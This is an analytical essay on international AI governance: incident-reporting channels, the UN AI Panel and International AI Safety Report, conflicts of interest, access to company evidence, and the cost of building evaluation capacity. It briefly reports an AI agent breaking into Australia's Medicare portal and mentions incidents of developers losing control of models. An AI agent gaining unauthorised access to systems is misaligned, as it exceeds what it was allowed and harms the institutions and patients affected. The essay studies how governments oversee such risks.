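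The government's wider plans include a new regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose large penalties, and legislation is likely in 2027. According to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays a Guardian report, ministers will consider requiring developers to maintain safety controls, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and respond to new standards. They will also consider making it a crime to develop a model that does harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

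Whether Australia could enforce such duties on a company in San Francisco depends on how far its law reaches, which a later comparison with drug regulation examines. Australia's experience is a warning to other countries that don't host developers. It is a rich ally of the United States with capable security agencies and an AI safety institute, yet it learned of an intrusion into its own health portal from the developer of the AI system that broke in, 83 days late and through an inbox for the public.

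### Could two governments agree more easily?

Concentration might make some agreements easier. The IPCC needs 195 governments to approve a summary, while the United States and China alone could make rules for the developers of most leading models. Governments found it easier to agree limits on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, in 1987 because a fairly small number of companies produced most of them.

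In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The two governments scheduled another exchange for November at the latest.

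As of 11 November, the two governments were still establishing the channel, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The governments made modest progress in seven weeks, but they moved faster than the IPCC's members have on their timetable.

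Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each country would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without those reports, a government may have no warning to pass on. The two countries would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

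The threshold could decide whether the channel is useful outside a catastrophe. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. An incident like the one in Australia would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would fall well short of that. A high threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also give the two sides little practice with the channel before a real emergency.

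Rivalry limits how much two host countries will tell each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. An incident report might reveal how a new model works or which systems are vulnerable. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chlorofluorocarbon producers also had trade secrets, but neither superpower expected leadership in refrigerants to decide a war.

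Two governments may still agree on ways to avoid accidents that neither wants. They have less reason to care whether safeguards work in Kiswahili, or whether a smaller country can test a model before its hospitals adopt it. The arrangement they have announced is also strictly bilateral, so it would not oblige anyone to tell Canberra if an American agent broke into another Australian portal. Washington and Beijing could fix this by agreeing to warn any country whose systems an incident had affected, even if other governments did not join the talks.

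## Does an expert panel modelled on the IPCC work for AI?

Much of the appeal of copying the IPCC is that a UN panel can't leave countries out, as Washington and Beijing can in their talks on AI. The UN AI Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* already do something similar for AI, but governments don't approve what their experts write, as they do at the IPCC.

### How the two bodies work

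Britain organised the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say over the text. According to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts of the first edition and could register dissent. Ireland's representative did so in the interim edition, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative". The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, had advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

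The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus in August 2025 and set out its rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

| | UN AI Panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
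| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them for three years | The British government chose the chair, who leads more than 100 contributors |
| Balance | At most two members of any nationality or employer, and co-chairs from one developed and one developing country | Each participating country or organisation names one adviser |
| Evidence | Existing research, including preprints and company documents | In the first edition, published work only, though some had not been through peer review |
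| Role of governments | They hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year but do not approve findings | Their nominees comment on drafts, and the writers decide |
| Independence rules | Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests | The experts have full discretion over the content |
| Money and staff | Voluntary donations, with a UN secretariat | Britain hosted the first edition, and its AI safety institute supplied expert staff |

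The UN panel looks more balanced by nationality than by employer. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists 40 members from 37 countries, and only four members are American or Chinese. But ten work mainly for American universities or companies, and only two of those ten are US nationals. Of the eight members from African countries, four hold university posts outside Africa, in the United States, Switzerland, Canada and Luxembourg. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may know far more about Senegal than her American colleagues, but she relies on Princeton for her salary and laboratory.

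Four members work mainly for American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. For geographical balance, they count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. The limit of two members per employer does little to restrict the industry's total share of seats, because twenty companies with two members each could still fill the panel.

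### The case for two reports

After a workshop in July 2024, when governments were still negotiating the UN panel, Pouget, Dennis and their co-authors argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous, inclusive and politically accepted at the same time.

One difficulty is deciding what the panel should cover. A report confined to the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that are more worried about missing the benefits, and without their support its findings might lead to little action. A broader report would take longer and give governments more to argue about.

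Peer-reviewed research is the most reliable evidence for an AI panel, but the newest information about advanced models often belongs to the companies that make them. Government officials who help to write a report are more likely to accept its findings, but they slow the work down and may weaken the text. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach a compromise.

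Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments taking part much as they do in the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own, but the two would keep separate schedules so that a dispute over one did not delay the other.

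They found no ideal host for the yearly report. The AI safety institutes had the technical staff but represented few countries. The OECD had long produced expert reports, but its membership was too narrow. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations, was more independent but depended on project funding.

The UN followed only part of this advice. Its panel covers a broad range of subjects, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but it reports every year and its experts have full control of the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the discussion of AI risks and still fail to win the political support that the UN is good at building. As a result, there are now two yearly reports by independent experts, and nobody produces the slower report that governments would negotiate. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs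 the other, which makes coordination easy but reduces the value of a second opinion.

Leaving governments out made sense because it probably saved time. The panel published its preliminary report less than five months after its members took office. The IPCC's members have argued for so long over a timetable that a panel needing governments' approval would probably still have been discussing its procedures in July.

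### Should governments have a say?

The IPCC's member states meet in a plenary that sets the panel's rules, including those on conflicts of interest and approving reports. The UN AI Panel has no such body. Its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them, as Tony Oweke explains in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He attributes this to a vague founding resolution, which governments adopted because they could not agree on anything more detailed.

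Oweke used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He reports that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence.

The developing countries' position has support from the early history of the IPCC. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hughes recalls that its first chairman said many countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. She also argues that officials learn the science by reviewing drafts and preparing for meetings. This matters most for governments with few other sources of advice. Many rich countries carry out national climate assessments, while many developing countries depend on the IPCC's. Similarly, the British and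 American governments can test frontier models themselves, but a small country's ministry may have little to go on except the panel's report.

However, Hughes's own findings show that many governments with a seat on the IPCC have little say in it. About 120 of the 195 member governments attend plenary sessions, and only around 40 take an active part in decisions and approvals. Participation in a plenary for AI would probably be just as uneven unless someone paid for delegates from poorer countries to prepare as well as to travel.

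Rich countries can point out that governments may pressure scientists to soften uncomfortable findings. This danger is greater in AI because a plenary would give the United States and China a say over text about their own leading companies.

Governments could still have a smaller role than they have in the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues describe how governments supply data to UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation, commission its reports and review its drafts without approving them. They thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. But it shows that governments can help choose what a panel studies without editing its findings. The UN AI Panel could publish governments' comments on its drafts, along with its replies, without giving anyone a veto.

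The present panel also isn't wholly independent of states. The General Assembly appointed its members and can decide in 2027 whether to continue it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund help pay for the panel. The UN named these donors but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions.

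### Does the panel strengthen the companies it warns about?

McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN has two incompatible aims. The panel worries that a handful of companies control AI, but it also wants poorer countries to adopt the technology quickly, which requires private investment. A country might build its own data centre through a local firm and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. The proposed Global Fund on AI could add to this dependence if technology companies contributed the computing power and training.

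The panel can reply that the General Assembly told it to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so it could not recommend redistributing control over computing power. McNeil accepts that the UN cannot impose such a change. The panel also discusses dependence openly. In its preliminary report, the United Nations notes that the maker of an open-weight model cannot revoke access to it and that users can keep sensitive data in their own country. Staying out of the AI economy also has drawbacks, including for patients who could have benefited from better screening.

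But the panel does discuss some remedies, and its choice of them supports McNeil's argument. It suggests preferential API access and computing credits for local developers, both of which would probably come from the dominant companies. It says less about how governments might reduce those companies' power. Even if a panel doesn't recommend policies, it can influence them through the options it chooses to describe.

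Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He thinks the panel's definition of AI, which revises earlier ones from the OECD and the EU, obscures the role of the people who design these systems. He credits the panel with stating elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. The definition is probably a compromise among 40 people, but officials may copy it into laws.

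### The case against any IPCC for AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market American think tank, objected to the idea of an IPCC for AI after the Bletchley summit. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* cites critics who say that the IPCC is too pessimistic, that its scientists are under pressure to conform, and that governments can fill its author teams with allies. The institute also fears that companies could end up needing an AI panel's approval before they sell models.

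The complaint about pessimism is hard to reconcile with the opposite complaint, that political compromise makes the IPCC too optimistic. The fear of licensing has little basis in the panel's current mandate, because the United Nations has said the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

It is less clear that the public will distinguish assessment from advocacy. In October 2026, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A reader who already distrusts the UN panel will notice that Bengio, its co-chair, is campaigning for regulation, even though the proposal is reasonable and scientists are entitled to political opinions.

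The IPCC's original task included recommending possible responses to climate change. After its first report, governments moved policymaking to a separate negotiating committee and left the IPCC to supply evidence. If governments create an AI regulator, they should likewise keep it separate from the expert panel and give it different leaders.

The worry about conformity deserves the most attention because people with very different politics share it. Tucker and colleagues, who want stronger governance of AI, criticise the UN panel for presenting a smooth consensus when its mandate is also to document disagreements. The panel states in its disclaimer that members broadly agree with the findings and need not endorse every point. But a reader cannot tell who disagreed about what. The one-sentence Irish objection to Bengio's interim report was more transparent than this disclaimer. The UN panel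 could print dissenting views beside the findings they concern.

### Evidence that companies own

IPCC authors may cite unpublished documents as long as reviewers can ask to see them. A frontier developer that shows outsiders its records only under a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to accept this rule. The first *International AI Safety Report* avoided the problem by using only published sources, but this meant its writers could not use proprietary or classified data.

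The UN panel has been more flexible about sources. Of the first 40 references in its preliminary report, eleven are preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Six are policies and technical documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own work. The panel needs such documents because only the developer can state its internal risk threshold.

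Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warns about developers assessing themselves but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They are right that the panel should explain how it corrects for this. Even independent sources can have ties to companies. The panel took its chart of rising test scores from Epoch AI, but OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the three tests in the chart.

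The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, takes the strict approach of using only evidence that the public can obtain. In March 2015, its experts classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority, which had also read manufacturers' unpublished studies, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two assessments also differed somewhat in scope, since IARC considered commercial products containing glyphosate as well as the pure chemical. Outsiders found it hard to judge how much the unpublished studies had mattered because they couldn't read them in full. In 2019 an EU court ruled that the authority had been wrong to withhold parts of them.

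An AI panel that uses only public evidence may miss what a company's own tests have found, but if it uses private evidence, readers have to trust its account of material they cannot see.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect companies' data, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass on the result. AI safety institutes could do this. Research on antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve so that drugs no longer kill them, has a working example. Since 2022, several drug companies have placed their data on resistant infections in a register that Vivli, a non-profit, runs for researchers. Those data are less commercially sensitive than a frontier model's training methods, so AI companies would probably share less.

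The EU has set up a panel of 60 experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Members must keep confidential any information they obtain in their work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October 2026, the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on incidents in which developers lost control of models. A confidential panel suits advice to a regulator, which can act on evidence that the public never sees. It would be harder to use for a global report that has to persuade governments with no access to the evidence.

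### Scientists who work for the industry

The IPCC lets company scientists help write its reports, though Hughes notes that most authors come from universities and government agencies. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil, for example, was a lead author of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Authors disclose their interests in confidence, and a standing committee reviews the disclosures.

The IPCC is stricter about lobbying. At first, business and environmental groups could intervene while delegates approved a summary line by line. At one session in 1995, people saw an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, interacting with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, which appeared to be delaying progress. The IPCC then limited these interventions. Such groups can still nominate authors and comment on drafts.

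IARC can invite specialists with conflicts of interest to share their knowledge, but they may not draft the text on cancer data or take part in the final classification. Company representatives may attend as observers. Ties to campaign groups also count as conflicts. At the glyphosate meeting, Christopher Portier was an invited specialist rather than a full member because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund.

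| Body | What company scientists may do | Disclosure of interests |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Write chapters as members of a team | Confidential, with review by a standing committee |
| IARC | Advise or observe, without deciding the classification | Summarised in the published list of participants |
| EU scientific panel | Nothing as members, since experts should be independent of AI providers | Published for each expert |
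| UN AI Panel | Serve as full members | To the UN, which had published none by July 2026 |

The IPCC can be lenient about conflicts of interest because its evidence is mostly public. If an author from an oil company misrepresented a paper, other authors and hundreds of reviewers could read it and object. The UN AI Panel has copied this leniency without the same protection. When members discuss an unpublished safety test, those who work for the developer may be the only ones who know whether the public account is complete, and their contracts probably forbid them to reveal it. The panel could therefore take on their conflicts of interest without gaining access to the data.

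There are reasons not to remove every company scientist from the panel. Companies hire a large share of new AI PhDs, and an assessment written without any company scientists would miss practical knowledge of how developers build models. Tadesse, who runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, is also one of the panel's few members who work in East Africa. A sensible compromise would be to treat company scientists as IARC treats invited specialists, letting them explain methods and point out errors while people without a stake in the outcome decide what the evidence shows. The resolution already allows the panel to consult outside experts.

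Tucker and colleagues recommend public declarations of interest from each member, a standing committee to review them, and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They also want a clearer separation between the panel and its secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to draw on staff from across the UN. The UN brought in people from other agencies, but the office still coordinates them. It maintains that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

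### Lessons for a panel on drug resistance

In 2024, UN members asked for an independent panel on antimicrobial resistance, and many supporters hoped to model it on the IPCC. Hughes wrote her study for a workshop in Lagos in April 2025 on what such a panel should learn from earlier ones. She had studied the IPCC since 2008 and drew on more than 40 interviews, a survey of authors and observation of its meetings.

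She mainly recommends that the people who hold the relevant knowledge and the people who will have to act on the findings both help design the panel. She also wants a formal way to hold those who must act accountable for what they do with the findings. The IPCC went a long time without one, until the Paris Agreement made its reports a formal input to the global stocktake.

Hughes also recommends giving participants from poorer countries practical support over many years. The IPCC has a trust fund that pays for their travel, but some have had to go home before the end when meetings overran. Its technical staff have usually worked at the institution of the co-chair from a rich country, whose research networks then dominated the report. In one earlier cycle, only half of the official contacts in developing countries nominated any authors, compared with over 90 per cent of those in developed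 countries. She suggests using regional representatives to find experts whom governments overlook, and holding meetings where they can attract local researchers.

The second recommendation would be easy to apply to AI. The UN panel meets mostly online, which reduces travel but favours members with reliable internet connections and assistants, as IPCC authors found when their meetings went online during the pandemic. A small fund for research assistants would help members who have neither the time nor the staff to read hundreds of papers.

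Hughes's principle is harder to apply to AI. In drug resistance, much of the knowledge is in hospitals, public laboratories and farms, and those who must act include health and agriculture ministries. In AI, the companies hold much of the knowledge and would also have to carry out many of the safeguards. Following the principle literally would let frontier developers help design a panel that governments took care to protect from them. The companies should be formally required to answer the panel's questions and allowed to comment publicly on its drafts, but they should have no part in choosing its members or approving its findings.

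The panel also has no treaty to inform, whereas the IPCC has the climate convention. The panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting with no power to regulate or enforce. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to set up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. If governments agreed to a framework, they could require it to respond to the panel's findings.

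### What balanced membership can still do

The choice of members appears to affect which topics the UN panel notices. In its preliminary report, the panel notes that AI developers build and test models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The studies it cites include one that member Anna Korhonen co-wrote on how AI creates a hierarchy of languages, and one by another member, Tuka Alhanai, on improving models' performance in African languages. A panel of safety researchers from San Francisco might have left the subject out. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk for the same reason, since this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. The panel could defend both choices more easily if it published how it ranks its topics.

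Some panel members also have more influence outside the panel than others. When the UN Security Council discussed the dangers of AI in September 2026, Bengio spoke alongside the heads of technology companies. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that his co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, did not speak, and that apart from the member countries' representatives, no speaker came from the global south or civil society. The Security Council could have avoided this by inviting both co-chairs.

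The panel is still worth having for governments outside the United States and China. Mila reports that the co-chairs see their work as a common baseline that any government can use. Because no government approved the text, an official in Nairobi can cite it in an argument with a developer or a powerful state without first defending a diplomatic compromise. Members from many countries can also insist that a finding from American offices or English-language tests does not automatically hold elsewhere.

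The panel has achieved this much without the public literature that the IPCC relied on, so balanced membership is still useful for AI. But nationality is a poor measure of balance when a quarter of the members work for American institutions. The General Assembly should also count how many members have employers outside the two main host countries, and limit the number from the AI industry as a whole. It can change the rules when it reviews the panel in 2027. The UN could publish the members' declarations of interest sooner, since it already has them.

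## Can training and new institutions give more countries the skills to assess AI?

Even if its members are chosen fairly, the UN AI Panel needs a larger pool of experts to draw from, which capacity building is meant to supply. Health funders have tried this on a large scale in Africa, and their programmes give some idea of what it costs, how long it takes and where trainees go afterwards.

### What H3Africa built

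Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) began when members of the African Society of Human Genetics approached the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Wellcome, a British medical charity. They wanted African scientists to lead research on the genetic causes of disease. Until then, such research had mostly left out African patients. The funders put in $176 million, by H3Africa's count. The money lasted ten years, until August 2022, and paid for 51 projects, according to Fogarty International Center's *Resources developed by H3Africa endure beyond its end* (2022).

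It also paid for shared facilities that a single research grant rarely covers. The consortium set up stores of DNA samples in Nigeria, Uganda and South Africa, and its computing network grew to 18 facilities, according to *Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa)*, the closing presentation by Troyer, an NIH programme director.

In 2017 the NIH agreed to fund four African degree programmes in bioinformatics, which uses computing to analyse biological data. Jjingo, Walakira and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways, outputs and impact of NIH-supported bioinformatics and genomics graduate trainees*, followed the students over seven years. The universities spent at least the first year getting the courses accredited and hiring teachers, so nobody graduated until the fourth year. By 2024 the programmes had enrolled 220 master's students, of whom 112 had graduated, and 53 PhD students, of whom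 20 had graduated. Among students enrolled long enough to finish, 101 of 130 master's students and 17 of 25 PhD students had graduated.

Some graduates now do work that their countries' institutions had struggled to do. Two work at Uganda's national health laboratories, where they analyse genetic sequences from HIV, Ebola, cholera and other infections. The courses also continued after their grants ended. At Makerere University in Kampala, 65 per cent of current students fund themselves. But about 90 per cent of master's students with fellowships finished, well above the overall rate, and some self-funded students dropped out because they ran out of money.

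The programmes' own leaders and teachers collected these data, and they had no comparison group, so nobody knows what the graduates would have done otherwise. Evaluations of other programmes have similar weaknesses. DELTAS Africa spent $100 million from Wellcome and the British government on 11 research consortia, and trained or mentored 2,011 people in its first phase, according to the Science for Africa Foundation's *DELTAS Africa Factsheet* (2023). *How to improve research capacity strengthening efforts* (Kasprowicz, Jeffery and colleagues, 2023) examined how four of the consortia measured their own progress. Of the 222 indicators in their plans, one measured impact, and most of the others counted things like publications, courses and meetings.

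Impact may also appear only after a grant ends. *Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative* focuses on the first phase of DELTAS, which began in 2015, because this kind of work can take so long to show results. The health programmes are therefore good evidence that outside money can train people and start courses that last, but much weaker evidence that the training improved anyone's health.

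### What an evaluator needs

H3Africa's trainees had an advantage because the samples were in Africa and DNA sequencing had recently become cheap enough for African laboratories. A newly trained AI evaluator needs colleagues, computing power, sets of test questions and access to models, and a funder can supply only some of these.

| Need | What a grant can buy | What it can't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Degrees, salaries and placements at other institutes | Pay that matches a frontier developer's for long |
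| Computing power | Chips to run open-weight models, or paid requests to closed ones | Further testing after the grant ends |
| Model access | Whatever the developer sells to the public | The inside of a closed model, or a version not yet on sale |
| Test sets | New questions, and specialists to write and check them | Questions that their owner keeps private |

Ownership can limit access to test sets, even though they look like the easiest item to obtain. OpenAI owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch may test any company's model on them but can't share them without OpenAI's written permission. Without that permission, even a well-funded institute in Nairobi could not repeat the test to check Epoch's results.

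A newer test has none of these restrictions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. The problems and the code for running the test are public. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so an institute could run the test without employing a mathematician to mark the answers.

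Public tests go out of date quickly, however, so an institute that buys a test set will soon have to buy another. By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. No solution was old enough to have been in the training data of the models tested so far, but future models may reproduce the answers from their training data.

### The cost of one evaluation

FrontierMath Erdős measures mathematical ability, not danger, but it is a useful example of testing costs because Epoch published what it spent. Epoch tested five models, giving each one attempt at each of 68 problems, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time per attempt. Testing one model could therefore cost at most $20,400 (68 × $300), and testing all five at most $102,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

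Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Including the original run, Astra made 192 attempts at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $1,150 each. It solved three more problems, for a total of five.

The fourteen successful attempts cost at most $5,400 in total, so almost all the money went on attempts that failed. Epoch couldn't have avoided this by choosing problems better, because nobody knew in advance which ones Astra could solve. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability has the same difficulty and must pay for many failed attempts before concluding that a model probably lacks it.

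Spending too little on testing can make a model look less capable than it is. The successful attempts at the three extra problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, all above the $300 limit. An institute that could afford only the basic run would have reported that Astra could solve two of the problems when it could solve at least five. This error hardly matters in mathematics, but the same error in a test of hacking skill would make a model look safer than it was.

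| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Testing one model on FrontierMath Erdős | $20,400 at most |
| All of Epoch's attempts with GPT-6 Astra | Over $220,000 |
| One of the four bioinformatics programmes, per year | $250,000 |
| An average H3Africa project | $3.5 million |
| Computing power to train GPT-4 | $78 million |

The third figure comes from a $5 million award that the Fogarty International Center announced for the bioinformatics training, divided evenly among four programmes over five years. The fourth divides H3Africa's whole budget by its 51 projects, so it includes shared costs. The last is an estimate from Stanford's 2024 AI Index, which put the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Training either model cost about as much as all or a large part of H3Africa's ten-year budget, and newer frontier models have probably cost more.

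An ordinary research grant is enough to test a model but nowhere near enough to train a frontier one. Epoch's figures, though, cover only the computing for a single test, not the salaries of the people who designed it and checked the results. METR and Redwood's investigators used roughly $400,000 of credits at OpenAI, which would have paid for one of the bioinformatics programmes for more than a year and a half.

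Testing is also a recurring expense. An institute that ran a test like Epoch's on ten new models a year would spend about $200,000 annually on computing, much of it paid to the companies that made the models. It could ask those companies for free credits, as METR does, but a small institute with no other source of computing would find it harder to publish a result they disliked.

### Keeping the people

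A public institute has to compete for staff with the companies it assesses. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised research posts in 2025 at up to £145,000 (about $190,000), which is very high for the British civil service. Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs that year with salaries starting above $300,000, not counting company shares. One such salary would exceed a year's funding for a bioinformatics programme. A ministry in Nairobi or Brasília is unlikely to match even the British offer.

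Health programmes also lose people they train. A quarter of the 20 PhD graduates in Jjingo's study went to institutions outside Africa, mainly in western Europe and North America, though the proportion could easily be different in a larger group. The researchers point out that emigrants can still work with colleagues at home, and some do.

AI evaluators who leave for a frontier developer will find it harder to keep working with former colleagues. A geneticist in Boston can analyse data and publish with a former colleague in Kampala, but an employee of a frontier developer usually can't discuss unreleased models with anyone outside the company. Her former colleagues lose her skills and don't benefit from what she learns there.

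Losing a few people can also damage the training. Almost all the PhD students and graduates of the bioinformatics programmes teach or supervise the master's students, and the universities rely on this to replace their staff. An AI course with six qualified teachers might close if three of them left for industry.

The United Nations suggests retention programmes, regional residencies and doctorates shared between universities. Governments could also make public service a condition of scholarships. Singapore, for example, requires many of the students it sponsors to work in the public service for several years after graduating. This would keep people long enough to train their successors, but would do little to keep them afterwards.

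### Money for chips, and a little for assessment

Some governments outside the United States and China have put large sums into AI, but mostly into computing and business. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, then about $1.25 billion. The largest share, about ₹4,560 crore, was for computing power, while "safe and trusted AI" received about ₹20 crore ($2.5 million), or 0.2 per cent of the total. Brazil's AI plan of July 2024 proposed about R$23 billion (some $4 billion) over four years, with less than 0.5 per cent for regulation and governance.

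Assessors will get more help than these percentages suggest, because they can use the chips too. By late 2025 India was offering researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 chips at subsidised prices, which an Indian university could use to test open-weight models. India has also set up an AI safety institute that works through universities and other partners instead of one central laboratory. This spreads the work around the country, but it may make it harder to build a team large enough to test a frontier model in the short time before its release.

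Smaller schemes rely on existing networks. The ILINA Program in Nairobi offers African researchers fellowships in AI safety and governance, and South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing gives academics time on its machines. Kenya has also joined the international network of AI safety institutes. For a small country, joining such a network may be better than building an institute that tries to do everything, since the country's staff can learn from Singaporean or British colleagues while contributing knowledge of languages those colleagues don't speak.

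### The Global Fund on AI

The largest proposal for funding such work is the Global Fund on AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he described as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. He said countries needed skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). The Daily Tribune (2026) describes the fund's purpose as "building basic capacity in developing countries".

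The target is about 17 times H3Africa's budget. Split equally among the 118 countries that the UN counts as absent from the main discussions on AI governance, it would give each about $25 million. That would fund a small testing institute for years, but it would have covered less than a third of the cost of the computing used to train GPT-4. Assessment would also have to share the money with everything else on Guterres's list.

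Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several options that the United Nations has put to the General Assembly. Governments could issue bonds backed by future donations, so that countries could spend the money sooner. Creditors could forgive debts if the borrower spent the savings on AI capacity. The fund could also pay grants only when recipients achieved results agreed in advance.

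Spending early makes sense because training takes four years and AI changes within months. Tying payments to results is riskier. The DELTAS consortia could easily count courses and publications but found it hard to measure what these achieved. An institute whose next payment depended on how many people it trained would have an incentive to put numbers ahead of quality. The fund could instead pay for a few demonstrations of skill, such as repeating a published evaluation and explaining why the results differed.

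As of July 2026, the UN AI Panel still called the fund "proposed" and said only that it may help. McNeil worries that contributions from technology companies would deepen dependence on them. This is a particular concern for assessment because a company could withdraw donated computing time after a critical report, so donors who want independent evaluators should give cash instead of computing time.

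### Building, testing or governing

People disagree about what this training should be for. The co-chairs of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, stressed moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to "develop, shape and govern" it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Few countries have the resources to do all three well, and each needs different people.

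The case for building models is partly political. The UN AI Panel argues that countries increasingly need computing power within their borders for autonomy, leverage and national security, and that those without infrastructure or testing capacity may lose talent and influence over standards. Some skills are also hard to learn without training a model, such as recognising when a model scored well because the test questions were in its training data. But the panel expects that countries may have to form coalitions to pool the money, chips, energy and people that development now takes.

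The educational argument is stronger than the strategic one, and acting on it costs much less. Students can learn how training works from a small model like Pythia-1B, which many universities can afford. That would prepare them to examine other people's models, even if their own country never builds a large one.

Testing imported models is affordable by Epoch's figures, at least for models that anyone can buy or download. But training evaluators doesn't give them deeper access, and a country could spend years preparing them only for developers to turn them away. Governments therefore need to negotiate access, either directly or through an institute that already has it, while they train people.

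Governing the use of AI requires the least access and perhaps the most people. Hospitals, schools and ministries have to decide which systems to buy, what to ask of suppliers and when to stop using a product that is causing harm. Few of these decision-makers need to know how to design an evaluation, but they do need to recognise a bad one. Governments in rich countries are short of such people too, so this training could be useful in Germany as well as in Kenya.

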